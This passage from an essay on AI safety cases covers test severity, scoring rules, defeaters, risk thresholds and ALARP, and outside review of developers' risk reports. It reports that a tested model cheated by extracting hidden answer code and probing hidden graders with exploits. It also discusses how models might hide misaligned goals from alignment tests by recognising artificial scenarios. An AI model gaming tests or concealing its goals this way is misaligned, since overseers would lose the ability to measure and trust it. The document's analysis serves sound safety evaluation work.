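The last column shows that a weak test can still give a useful warning. Even if 70% of dangerous models pass, a model that fails is probably dangerous, because hardly any safe ones fail. A developer therefore has good reason to run such a test and act on a failure, but little reason to cite a pass in a safety case.

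A reviewer's confidence after a test also depends on their confidence before it. Someone who was already 90% confident that a model was safe would be 92% confident after it passed the weaker test. A developer that reported the 92% as the result of its testing would mostly be reporting what it believed beforehand.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a related measure, which dates from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. A safe model is 9.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the stronger test, but only about 1.4 times as likely to pass the weaker one. A developer would need passes on eight independent tests like the weaker one to match a single pass on the stronger test, and tests this similar would rarely be independent.

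Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually put numbers on these judgements, but their example shows how the comparison can expose weak evidence. A team argues that its scoring software is reliable because the software worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The team would have seen the same results on the old version whether or not the software can score the changed parts correctly, so those results are worthless as evidence about the changed parts. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by relying on an automated grader that it had checked only on an older model that never tried to deceive the grader.

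To use these calculations, a developer has to know how often a dangerous model would pass the test. It can estimate this by taking models known to have the ability, telling or training some of them to hide it, and running the test on them. If seven out of ten pass, the test is weak. The true rate may be even higher, because a model that learned by itself to hide an ability may do so better than one following instructions. Without such an estimate, a developer has no grounds for assuming that the rate is 10%.

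This arithmetic does not depend on how many developers use the test. If all twelve developers with published policies adopted the weaker test, a pass would still raise confidence only from 50% to 58%.

### Scoring rules chosen before the results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

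METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it.

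Buntz (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Under METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised it to over 270 hours. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

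A developer that could choose between such figures after seeing them would be tempted to pick the one that suited its case, which would also make the test less severe. Suppose a developer has three ways of scoring a test, each of which would pass 10% of dangerous models, and it reports whichever result is best. If the three are independent, 27% of dangerous models will pass at least one of them, and confidence after a pass falls from 90% to about 79%. The loss is smaller if the scoring methods tend to agree, but the developer's only gain is a better chance of passing. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason.

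METR set its rule in advance and still didn't trust the 11.3 hours it produced. A fixed rule stops people from choosing the result they like, but it doesn't guarantee that the result measures the right thing. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging how well a model does honest programming work. In an inability argument, the same rule favours the developer, because a low score supports the claim that the model can't do something. A model that finds a bug in its test environment and uses it to steal the answer has shown some of the skill that a safety case about hacking is meant to rule out. In that case, the developer should count the attempt as a success, or at least report it separately.

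METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Since METR did not trust its main measurement, it must have relied largely on other evidence. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, among other things. A safety case that used METR's conclusion would have to explain how that evidence supports the conclusion. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

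The problem may be getting worse. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Searching for objections

Francis Bacon suggested four centuries ago that people should establish a claim by eliminating the alternatives, not by collecting examples that agree with it. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) applies this idea to safety cases. It argues that a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has removed the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only when someone explains which doubt the test removes.

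They divide defeaters into three kinds, which are easy to illustrate with the claim that a model cannot help a novice with a cyberattack:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a novice who has used the model to break into a company.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The test logs might come from an earlier version of the model.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the conclusion might not follow. The model may have failed only because the testers gave it too little time.

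Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a keypad on a medical device, whose manufacturer claims that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. They find six reasons to doubt this claim, and the evidence removes four of them. They write this result as "4|6", read as "four out of six", which is a count and not a probability. They pay more attention to the two remaining doubts, that the people who tried the keypad or the conditions in which they used it may not have been typical. A reviewer can follow up both doubts, whereas a confidence figure of 67% alone would not show what to check.

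*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle objections as a case develops. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates, the software treats that part and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so the team cannot declare the case complete. If the doubt proves correct, the team must change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as too minor to matter. If it proves wrong, the team can keep it on record with an explanation, in case a later reader has the same worry.

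One weakness of the software is that it assumes each step is sound unless somebody has attached a doubt to it, so a case that nobody has tried to attack looks much like one that has survived a determined attack. Bloomfield and colleagues also leave methods for finding defeaters to a separate document. The earlier proposal for Assurance 2.0 suggests having a different team write a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe.

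A search for objections is a kind of test, so its weight as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a serious flaw if there was one. If challengers with six months and full access find no serious flaw, that is good evidence that there isn't one, because they would probably have found it. The same result means little if they had only three days and a few selected documents, since they would probably have missed the flaw. A safety case should therefore record who searched, for how long and with what access, as well as the objections they raised.

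### Reasons to reopen the case

A safety case describes a model at a particular time, and the model may later change without its users knowing. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build products on another company's language models, which that company may update without notice. If a hospital has a safety case for such a product, the underlying model may no longer be the one the hospital tested.

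A developer or user should state in advance what would reopen a safety case. Triggers include a new version of the model, a new tool, a successful jailbreak, and a better prompting method that raises the scores of similar models. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed managing safety cases dynamically, and Lee and colleagues build on this approach by linking safety claims to live measurements. If a filter starts to miss more harmful requests than the safety case allows for, the monitoring system could flag the claim about the filter and everything that depends on it.

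A safety case must state what would reopen it. A developer that counts a passed test in favour of its model must also count a later failure against it. If nothing that happened after release could reopen the case, the developer's confidence was never based on observation. The developer should state these triggers in advance because, once the product is earning money, it has a financial incentive to treat each new problem as minor.

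Live measurements only detect changes that someone thought to measure. Every figure on a dashboard may also be within its limits while the argument connecting those figures to safety is wrong, and frequent updates could make the safety case look more reliable than it is.

### One template judged twice

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify. The template sets out an inability argument that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

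The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with some technical knowledge but no security expertise looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. To do this, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer sets the pass mark by estimating how people at each skill level would do. It must also show that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

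The template does very well if the standard is common practice. Goemans and colleagues say that developers largely rely on inability arguments for current systems, and AISI calls this the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template cites best practice as evidence in several places, including published guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities and audits of the company's quality management. For sophisticated attackers, it requires the best available methods of bringing out those abilities, which is more than some developers commit to in their policies. An official looking for industry consensus would probably approve a completed version and might recommend it to others as an example.

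The results on the criteria for evidence and argument are more mixed. On coverage, the template requires the developer to justify how it divides up the risks, and to show that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. But it allows the developer to test only the "easiest" risk models, on the grounds that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. A model might be bad at guiding a beginner through an attack and still search code for weaknesses faster than any expert. Goemans and colleagues leave for later work attacks by AI systems acting alone and attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.

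The template states most of its steps clearly and marks some assumptions as having no evidence. The main exception is claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticised this claim for having no argument behind it. The template's evidence for it is that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly.

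A bigger problem is that a developer that does these three things has shown that it would respond to a novel attack, not that its model cannot help with one. The missing step must be something like "if the developer will detect any novel attack and stop it before it does serious harm, the risk is acceptable". That might be true of a model the company runs on its own computers, but it is false of a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take every copy offline. Goemans and colleagues recognise this difficulty with open models, but the wording of C2.2 obscures it.

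The template is also weak on severity. It calls for thorough testing but not for an estimate of how often a dangerous model would pass. Its standard for thoroughness is the state of the art, so if the best available methods are poor, a developer could follow all of them and still have a test that most dangerous models pass. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious pass marks to allow for this. That would help by letting fewer dangerous models pass, though more safe ones would fail.

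METR's experience with Sol points to a gap in the template that would have been hard to foresee. The template assumes that testers can underestimate a model in only two important ways, either by failing to bring out its abilities or because the model holds back on purpose. Sol's cheating fits neither, since the model was trying to succeed and METR's usual rule scored those attempts as failures. Capture-the-flag exercises have the same problem, since a model may steal the flag through a bug in the test, and the template has no rule for scoring this.

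The template lists eight defeaters, including the possibility that a novel attack causes harm before the developer can respond, and that executives would be unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. It suggests ways to address most of the eight but none for these two, both of which threaten C2.2. In Assurance 2.0, one unanswered defeater leaves a case unfinished. Goemans and colleagues offer the template only as a proof of concept and say that a comprehensive case would need to answer the defeaters. But a company that filled in the test scores and changed nothing else would have an unfinished case, even though it would have matched or exceeded common practice.

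The template does better on revision. It calls for a written procedure for updating the case when the threat changes, and an emergency procedure for shutting the model down. A developer would still have to decide how much the threat must change before the case needs updating.

Events since 2024 have made inability arguments about cyberattacks much harder to sustain for the most capable models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lacked the safeguards on the company's released products, so the breach is direct evidence of what such models can do without them. About 700 agents took part, so the breach doesn't prove that a novice with a single account could do the same. A narrow claim about novices might still be defensible, but not the broad claim that these models aren't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

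When AISI planned its work on safety cases, it thought that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for some severe risks, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. A developer can't keep using that argument once its models have those abilities. But if all developers kept using it anyway, the template would still match common practice.

A developer whose model can carry out serious attacks has to base its safety argument on its safeguards instead. The same criteria apply to that argument. For example, if a filter withstands a week of attacks by a red team, reviewers should ask how often a bad filter would pass the same test.

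### Whether the criteria are just another practice

A developer might reply that these criteria also come from practice, that of scientists and engineers. Statisticians taught researchers to plan their analysis in advance, and engineers developed hazard analysis. If the customs of AI companies cannot justify a standard, it may seem arbitrary to rely on the customs of other professions.

The reply is mistaken because how people learned a rule is not what makes it correct. Scientists may have learned from experience to distrust easy tests, but the reason to distrust them is mathematical. A result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false cannot change how likely the claim is. Anyone can work this out without knowing how scientists work, and it would still be true if every scientist ignored it.

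Engineers also break these rules fairly often, as Hawkins's complaints about existing safety cases show. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 partly because they had seen assurance cases "floundering" when faced with autonomous systems and other new challenges. If the criteria only described what engineers do, nobody could use them to identify bad practice.

Logic and probability apply to developers even if, as a follower of Goodman could argue, both rest on the inferences people are willing to accept. Developers accept those inferences too. A company that presents a low score as evidence of safety is assuming that a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Its safety case relies on that assumption, so the company cannot reject it when a reviewer asks whether it is true.

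The objection is stronger against requirements about how people work. Because people make mistakes and tend to favour their own side, engineers recommend writing down every step, keeping a record of defeaters and appointing a separate team of challengers. Whether these remedies help is a factual question, and there is little evidence about it. If experiments showed that teams that keep a record of defeaters overlook as many flaws as teams that don't, reviewers should stop requiring the record. But that result would give them no reason to accept a test that most dangerous models pass.

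## How much risk is acceptable

Reviewers who agree on the size of a risk still need a principle for deciding whether other people should have to bear it. They can't derive that principle from developers' own tolerance for risk.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), groups the principles regulators use into three kinds. An equity-based principle gives everyone a right to some level of protection, usually through a limit that nobody's risk may exceed. A utility-based principle weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. A technology-based principle requires state-of-the-art controls, whatever the risk.

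The technology-based principle helps little with frontier models, because most state-of-the-art controls on them are the developers' own and may be too weak. In other industries, HSE worries that the principle would demand too much, for example by requiring furniture factories to be as clean as drug factories.

### Fixed limits

HSE uses the following figures for the risk of death per year:

| Who is at risk | HSE's guideline |
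|---|---|
| A worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

A company may go ahead with a risk between one in a million and the upper limit if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If the risk is above the upper limit, the company normally may not go ahead, whatever the benefits. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the limits on individual risk rarely matter in practice, because most British industries keep risks well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

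Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for such limits on AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They point out that a limit chosen in advance stops a company from persuading itself afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company divide its safety budget sensibly between different dangers.

HSE's own figures come partly from practice. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE first used 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran. The limit for multiple deaths comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the danger from a group of industrial plants to be just tolerable after improvements. Setting limits this way is close to Starr's inference from the risks people live with, and shares some of its weaknesses. But the operators did not choose the limit, Parliament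 discussed the Canvey Island reports, and a written limit does not rise when a plant becomes more dangerous.

Limits on individual risk do little to prevent the largest disasters. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

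Limits for accidents with many deaths are stricter, but how strict depends on how fast they fall as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit, as Koessler and colleagues report, falls by a factor of a hundred whenever the number of deaths goes up tenfold. Extending such rules to human extinction, for which nobody designed them, gives wildly different answers:

| Rule | Highest yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone |
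|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, reduced in proportion to the number of deaths | 1 in 800 billion |
| The Dutch nuclear limit | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² |

No evidence about an AI system could support a claim as strong as either of the last two. Even for accidents that kill 1,000 people, existing limits vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and a Swiss one for tunnels and fixed installations that sets the limit at 1 in a billion.

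The figures AI researchers have used look lax beside most of these. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example threshold. If that covers a year, it would allow a disaster that kills thousands five times as often as HSE would tolerate an industrial accident that kills fifty. Greenblatt's figure for existential catastrophe was 0.25% in total. Spread over ten years, that is about 1 in 4,000 a year, two and a half times HSE's limit for a member of the public. He doubted that companies could show their risk was even that low.

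Researchers have since described what limits for frontier AI might look like, mostly without setting numbers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier. As an illustration, they suggest people might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend generous safety margins but explicitly draw no red lines.

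In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that any threshold should be justified but disagreed on how.

A limit also has to specify what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. The same issue arises between AI companies because, as Caputo and colleagues observe, society bears the combined risk from all of them. Suppose the public tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year from the whole industry, and ten companies release five models each. If every release gets an equal share, each may add at most 1 in 500,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for each release would allow about fifty times as much total risk.

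### What counts as a catastrophe

Applying a limit on catastrophes requires a definition of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophes as events on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that sets the financial threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet the first definition but not the second. The evaluation scores that framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, partly because the framework attaches no probability to any specific risk.

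Both definitions leave out smaller harms, which can add up. If a model gives bad financial advice that costs 100 million users $100 each, the total is $10 billion, although no single event was serious. This counts as a catastrophe only if the developer adds up the losses. A developer could also split one danger into several scenarios, each below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Raman and colleagues go much further in the other direction, with a set of "intolerable risks" including severe harm to human rights, greater inequality and an unwelcome change in society's values. This covers harms that a count of deaths would leave out, but a reviewer would struggle to decide when a model had changed values too much.

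For measurable harms, several limits are better than one cut-off. A developer that sets no limit for harms below a billion dollars has in effect accepted any number of them. Regulators of other industries often plot the highest frequency they will allow for accidents against the number of deaths, so that small accidents may happen more often than large ones but accidents of every size have a limit.

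### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) determines whether a company should reduce a risk further. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that an owner could leave out a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice it involved and the risk. A company must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

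HSE has no formula for how much more than the benefit a company must spend on a safety measure, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance, so this is a matter of judgement. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors start by expecting a company to spend up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE valued each life saved at about £1.3 million in 2003. On that basis, eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate it.

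Now suppose an AI developer estimates that its models have a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm, and that a new safeguard would cut this to 1 in 200. The safeguard lowers the chance by half a percentage point, and 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than $500 million a year. If the developer's estimates are ten times too low or too high, the answer changes in proportion:

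| True yearly chance of harm, without and with the safeguard | Yearly value of the safeguard | Highest yearly cost the developer must bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, then 1 in 20 (estimates too low) | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 200 (estimates correct) | $50 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2,000 (estimates too high) | $5 million | $50 million |

A safeguard that costs $200 million a year is required if the estimates are correct and optional if they are ten times too high. HSE therefore makes the company test how far its answer depends on its assumptions. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the limit but less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, if the developer's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it could confidently refuse only a safeguard that costs more than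 $5 billion a year. Because uncertainty counts against the company, it has a reason to improve its estimates.

HSE is also strict about which costs count. If an oil company stops production to install a safeguard, the oil is still in the ground, so the company can count little more than the interest on its delayed income. By the same reasoning, a developer that postponed a launch by three months could count only the sales it would never recover. That might still be a lot, because a model loses value as competitors improve theirs.

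ALARP depends partly on custom, although its arithmetic can obscure this. HSE's inspectors first check whether a company follows established good practice, and a company generally can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify not following it. However, HSE looks for good practice in laws, approved codes and government guidance, and also considers publications by standards bodies and trade associations. Where a hazard is new or existing practice doesn't control it adequately, HSE looks at what else would reduce the risk. Frontier AI is in that position, so a developer would have to compare the costs and benefits itself.

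Extinction poses a harder problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this, because whoever is responsible for the risk can decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the severity really is infinite, ALARP fails too, because any reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth an infinite amount and no cost could be grossly disproportionate to it. The developer also couldn't choose between safeguards, because halving the chance would be worth no more than reducing it by a millionth.

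One reply is to give extinction a very large but finite value. Valuing eight billion lives at HSE's 2003 figure gives about £11 quadrillion. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth roughly £11 million a year, and cutting it by one in a million roughly £11 billion. This lets the developer compare safeguards, although HSE derived its figure from ordinary accidents and the total leaves out future generations. But nobody can tell from the evidence whether an AI safeguard removes a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion risk, so an analyst could use this method to justify spending almost any amount.

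A more sensible approach is to limit the probability of extinction first and weigh costs only below that limit. HSE's framework works this way, since benefits that outweigh the costs cannot justify an intolerable risk. HSE even holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. Taken literally, that would rule out any model with the slightest chance of causing extinction, so someone would still have to choose a maximum acceptable probability.

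### When waiting is better than releasing

ALARP helps a developer decide on safeguards. The developer can decide whether to release a model now or later by comparing the expected costs of each.

Let p be the chance that releasing the model now leads to a harm of size H. Waiting costs D, which includes the company's lost income and the benefits that users go without, and it prevents a share r of the expected harm. On average, waiting saves p × r × H, so it is the better choice when

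p × r × H > D, or equivalently p > D / (r × H)

Suppose a delay of three months costs $100 million and gives the developer time to fix a fault that could cause $10 billion of harm. If the fix is certain to work, the developer should wait whenever p, the probability of that harm without the fix, is above 1%. If the fix would prevent only half of the expected harm, the threshold rises to 2%. A regulator that wanted ALARP's bias towards safety could multiply the harm by a disproportion factor. A factor of 10 would lower the 1% threshold to 0.1%.

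Koessler and colleagues describe the choice in terms of two mistakes, holding back a model whose risk was acceptable and releasing one whose risk was not. They recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger or harder to reverse. The formula includes no such margin. Under it, a certain loss of $100 million is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The Dutch nuclear limit differs from the formula because it is much stricter on large accidents than on small ones.

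The result also depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts. The developer might expect to pay only $500 million of the $10 billion, because victims couldn't trace the rest to its model or because it would go bankrupt first. If it counted only its own losses, it would release the model at any risk up to 20%, even though society would be better off waiting whenever the risk is above 1%.

Benefits to the public are just as hard to include. Maritime regulators used aviation to decide how much benefit should outweigh a death, and measured aviation's benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would not work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

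### Estimating the probability

All of these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for catastrophic risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, this is partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. If the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a company can't tell whether a rule to wait above 1% applies. A company under pressure to launch can also choose assumptions that produce a low figure.

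Breaking the risk into steps can help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping each route from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, to a different assessor, which makes it harder for any one person to aim for a convenient total. But small errors in the estimates for each stage compound. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If each assessor estimates 40% instead, the overall chance is about 1%.

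Caputo and colleagues think the risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate and so suits numerical limits, because organisations already report incidents and AI will probably cause minor harms before major ones. They consider the severity of losing control of an AI system much harder to estimate. For risks like that, they would describe scenarios and assign a tier according to how much of each scenario has come about. If that is impossible, they would base the tier on the system's capabilities.

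Developers already base their thresholds mostly on capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these thresholds express risk in terms of what a model can do rather than the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues defend capability thresholds as a temporary measure, because testing a model's capabilities is much more reliable than estimating its risk. They want developers to set a limit on risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

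To illustrate the middle step, suppose society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a model to carry out a biological attack, and about 100 people a year would try. Each attempt may then have at most about a 1 in 1 million chance of success. If 1,000 people would try, the limit drops to 1 in 10 million, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. A developer therefore can't justify a capability threshold without an assumption about the number of attackers, and should reconsider the threshold if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

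Koessler and colleagues think limits on risk should inform these decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold even when its own estimates suggest that the risk is too high, either because it distrusts the estimates or because the capability has large benefits. Distrust is understandable while estimates are so poor, but appealing to the benefits is risky if the company alone decides how large they are. Without the first two steps, a capability threshold is only a level at which a company has chosen to act.

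### Consent and fairness

Adding up costs and benefits ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer and users $6 billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, much of it in countries where hardly anyone uses the model. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the release easily passes the expected-cost test. People in those countries could still reasonably ask why they should bear a risk for someone else's benefit.

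Koessler and colleagues list consent among the established grounds for accepting a risk. But a rule that everyone at risk must agree would have stopped most power stations, and for frontier AI it would let any one of eight billion people veto a release.

Political approval is the usual substitute. In his 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could express a view.

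Public consultation can reveal expectations that a purely numerical limit on risk would not reflect. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government consulted on licensing companies that ran adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and licensing was normally for much more dangerous businesses, such as explosives factories. The public still wanted licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE suggests that people expected a very high standard of care from organisations that help young people to develop.

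Political approval is weaker than consent, because a majority can impose a risk on people who object. AI makes this problem worse, since a model released in one country can cause harm anywhere, and no parliament can consent on behalf of people in other countries. Caputo and colleagues note that AI companies currently set the level of risk themselves where regulators haven't intervened.

Fairness can still rule out some releases when consent is impossible. HSE's limit on risk to the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and American rules for oil and gas facilities are stricter near schools, hospitals and prisons. These protections matter when a danger falls on particular people. In a disaster that could kill anyone, executives and shareholders would be at risk too, so the unfairness lies mainly in who profits. A developer could reduce that unfairness for smaller harms by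 buying insurance or contributing to a compensation fund. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction, which is another reason to limit the chance of one directly.

### What a safety case would have to contain

The choice of principle affects what a developer has to write down:

| Principle | What the safety case must contain |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The limit and who set it; the estimated chance of each size of harm, with its uncertainty; the share of the total risk that this release would use |
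| Capability threshold in place of a limit on risk | The limit it comes from; the assumptions about attackers and safeguards that connect the two; what would show those assumptions to be wrong |
| ALARP | Every serious safeguard the developer considered; the cost and effect of those it rejected; the disproportion factor; the result under less favourable estimates |
| Expected cost | The alternatives to releasing now; the costs and benefits to the public as well as to the company; the probability of harm at which the decision would change |
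| Consent and fairness | Who bears the risk and who gains; what the people at risk were told; which public body approved the level of risk, and how the developer answered objections |

A developer can combine these principles, as HSE does when it applies ALARP below a fixed limit. This suits catastrophic risk best, because the limit holds however large the benefits are, and ALARP requires a company that has met the limit to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable.

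A developer could already list the safeguards it rejected, what they would have cost, and who would be harmed if it were wrong, because none of this requires a precise probability. But it can't yet give a defensible estimate of catastrophic risk to compare with a fixed limit. If its safety case gives only a range and the limit falls inside that range, the case has not shown that the model is acceptably safe, and the developer should say so in the case.

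## Who should judge, and how the method could be tested

Every safety case involves four roles: writing the case, reviewing it, setting the standard it has to meet, and bearing the risk if it is wrong. In the British nuclear industry, the operator writes the case and the regulator, ONR, judges it against standards it publishes. When an AI company approves its own case under its own safety framework, it fills the first three roles. It also bears part of the risk, because a disaster could ruin it, but most of the people who might get hurt work elsewhere and have no say in the decision.

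The company should write the safety case for its own system. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers know much more about their systems than regulators do, and that some of this knowledge would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. No similar argument supports letting the company assess its own safety case or set the standard the case must meet.

### Review inside the company

OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 keep the review in-house but spread it among several executives, any of whom can veto a training run. The executives can act immediately and ask for any record the company has. If three executives would each independently catch a bad safety case half the time, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But they work to the same launch date and read the same documents, so when one misses a flaw, the others will often miss it too.

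### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues from evidence that its models pose little risk, so the reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case. METR has published reviews of several, the first being *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its two reviews from spring 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6, are the best available record of what an outsider can find.

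METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it disputed much of the reasoning.

METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR was uncertain, since a model may behave well because it recognises that a scenario is artificial, and Anthropic had not studied this in depth. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the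 predecessor did, although it had not checked both models in the same way. Anthropic had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion.

The other dispute was over a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do so within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up with these five, four changed their answers and one never directly answered the question.

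METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic then questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk.

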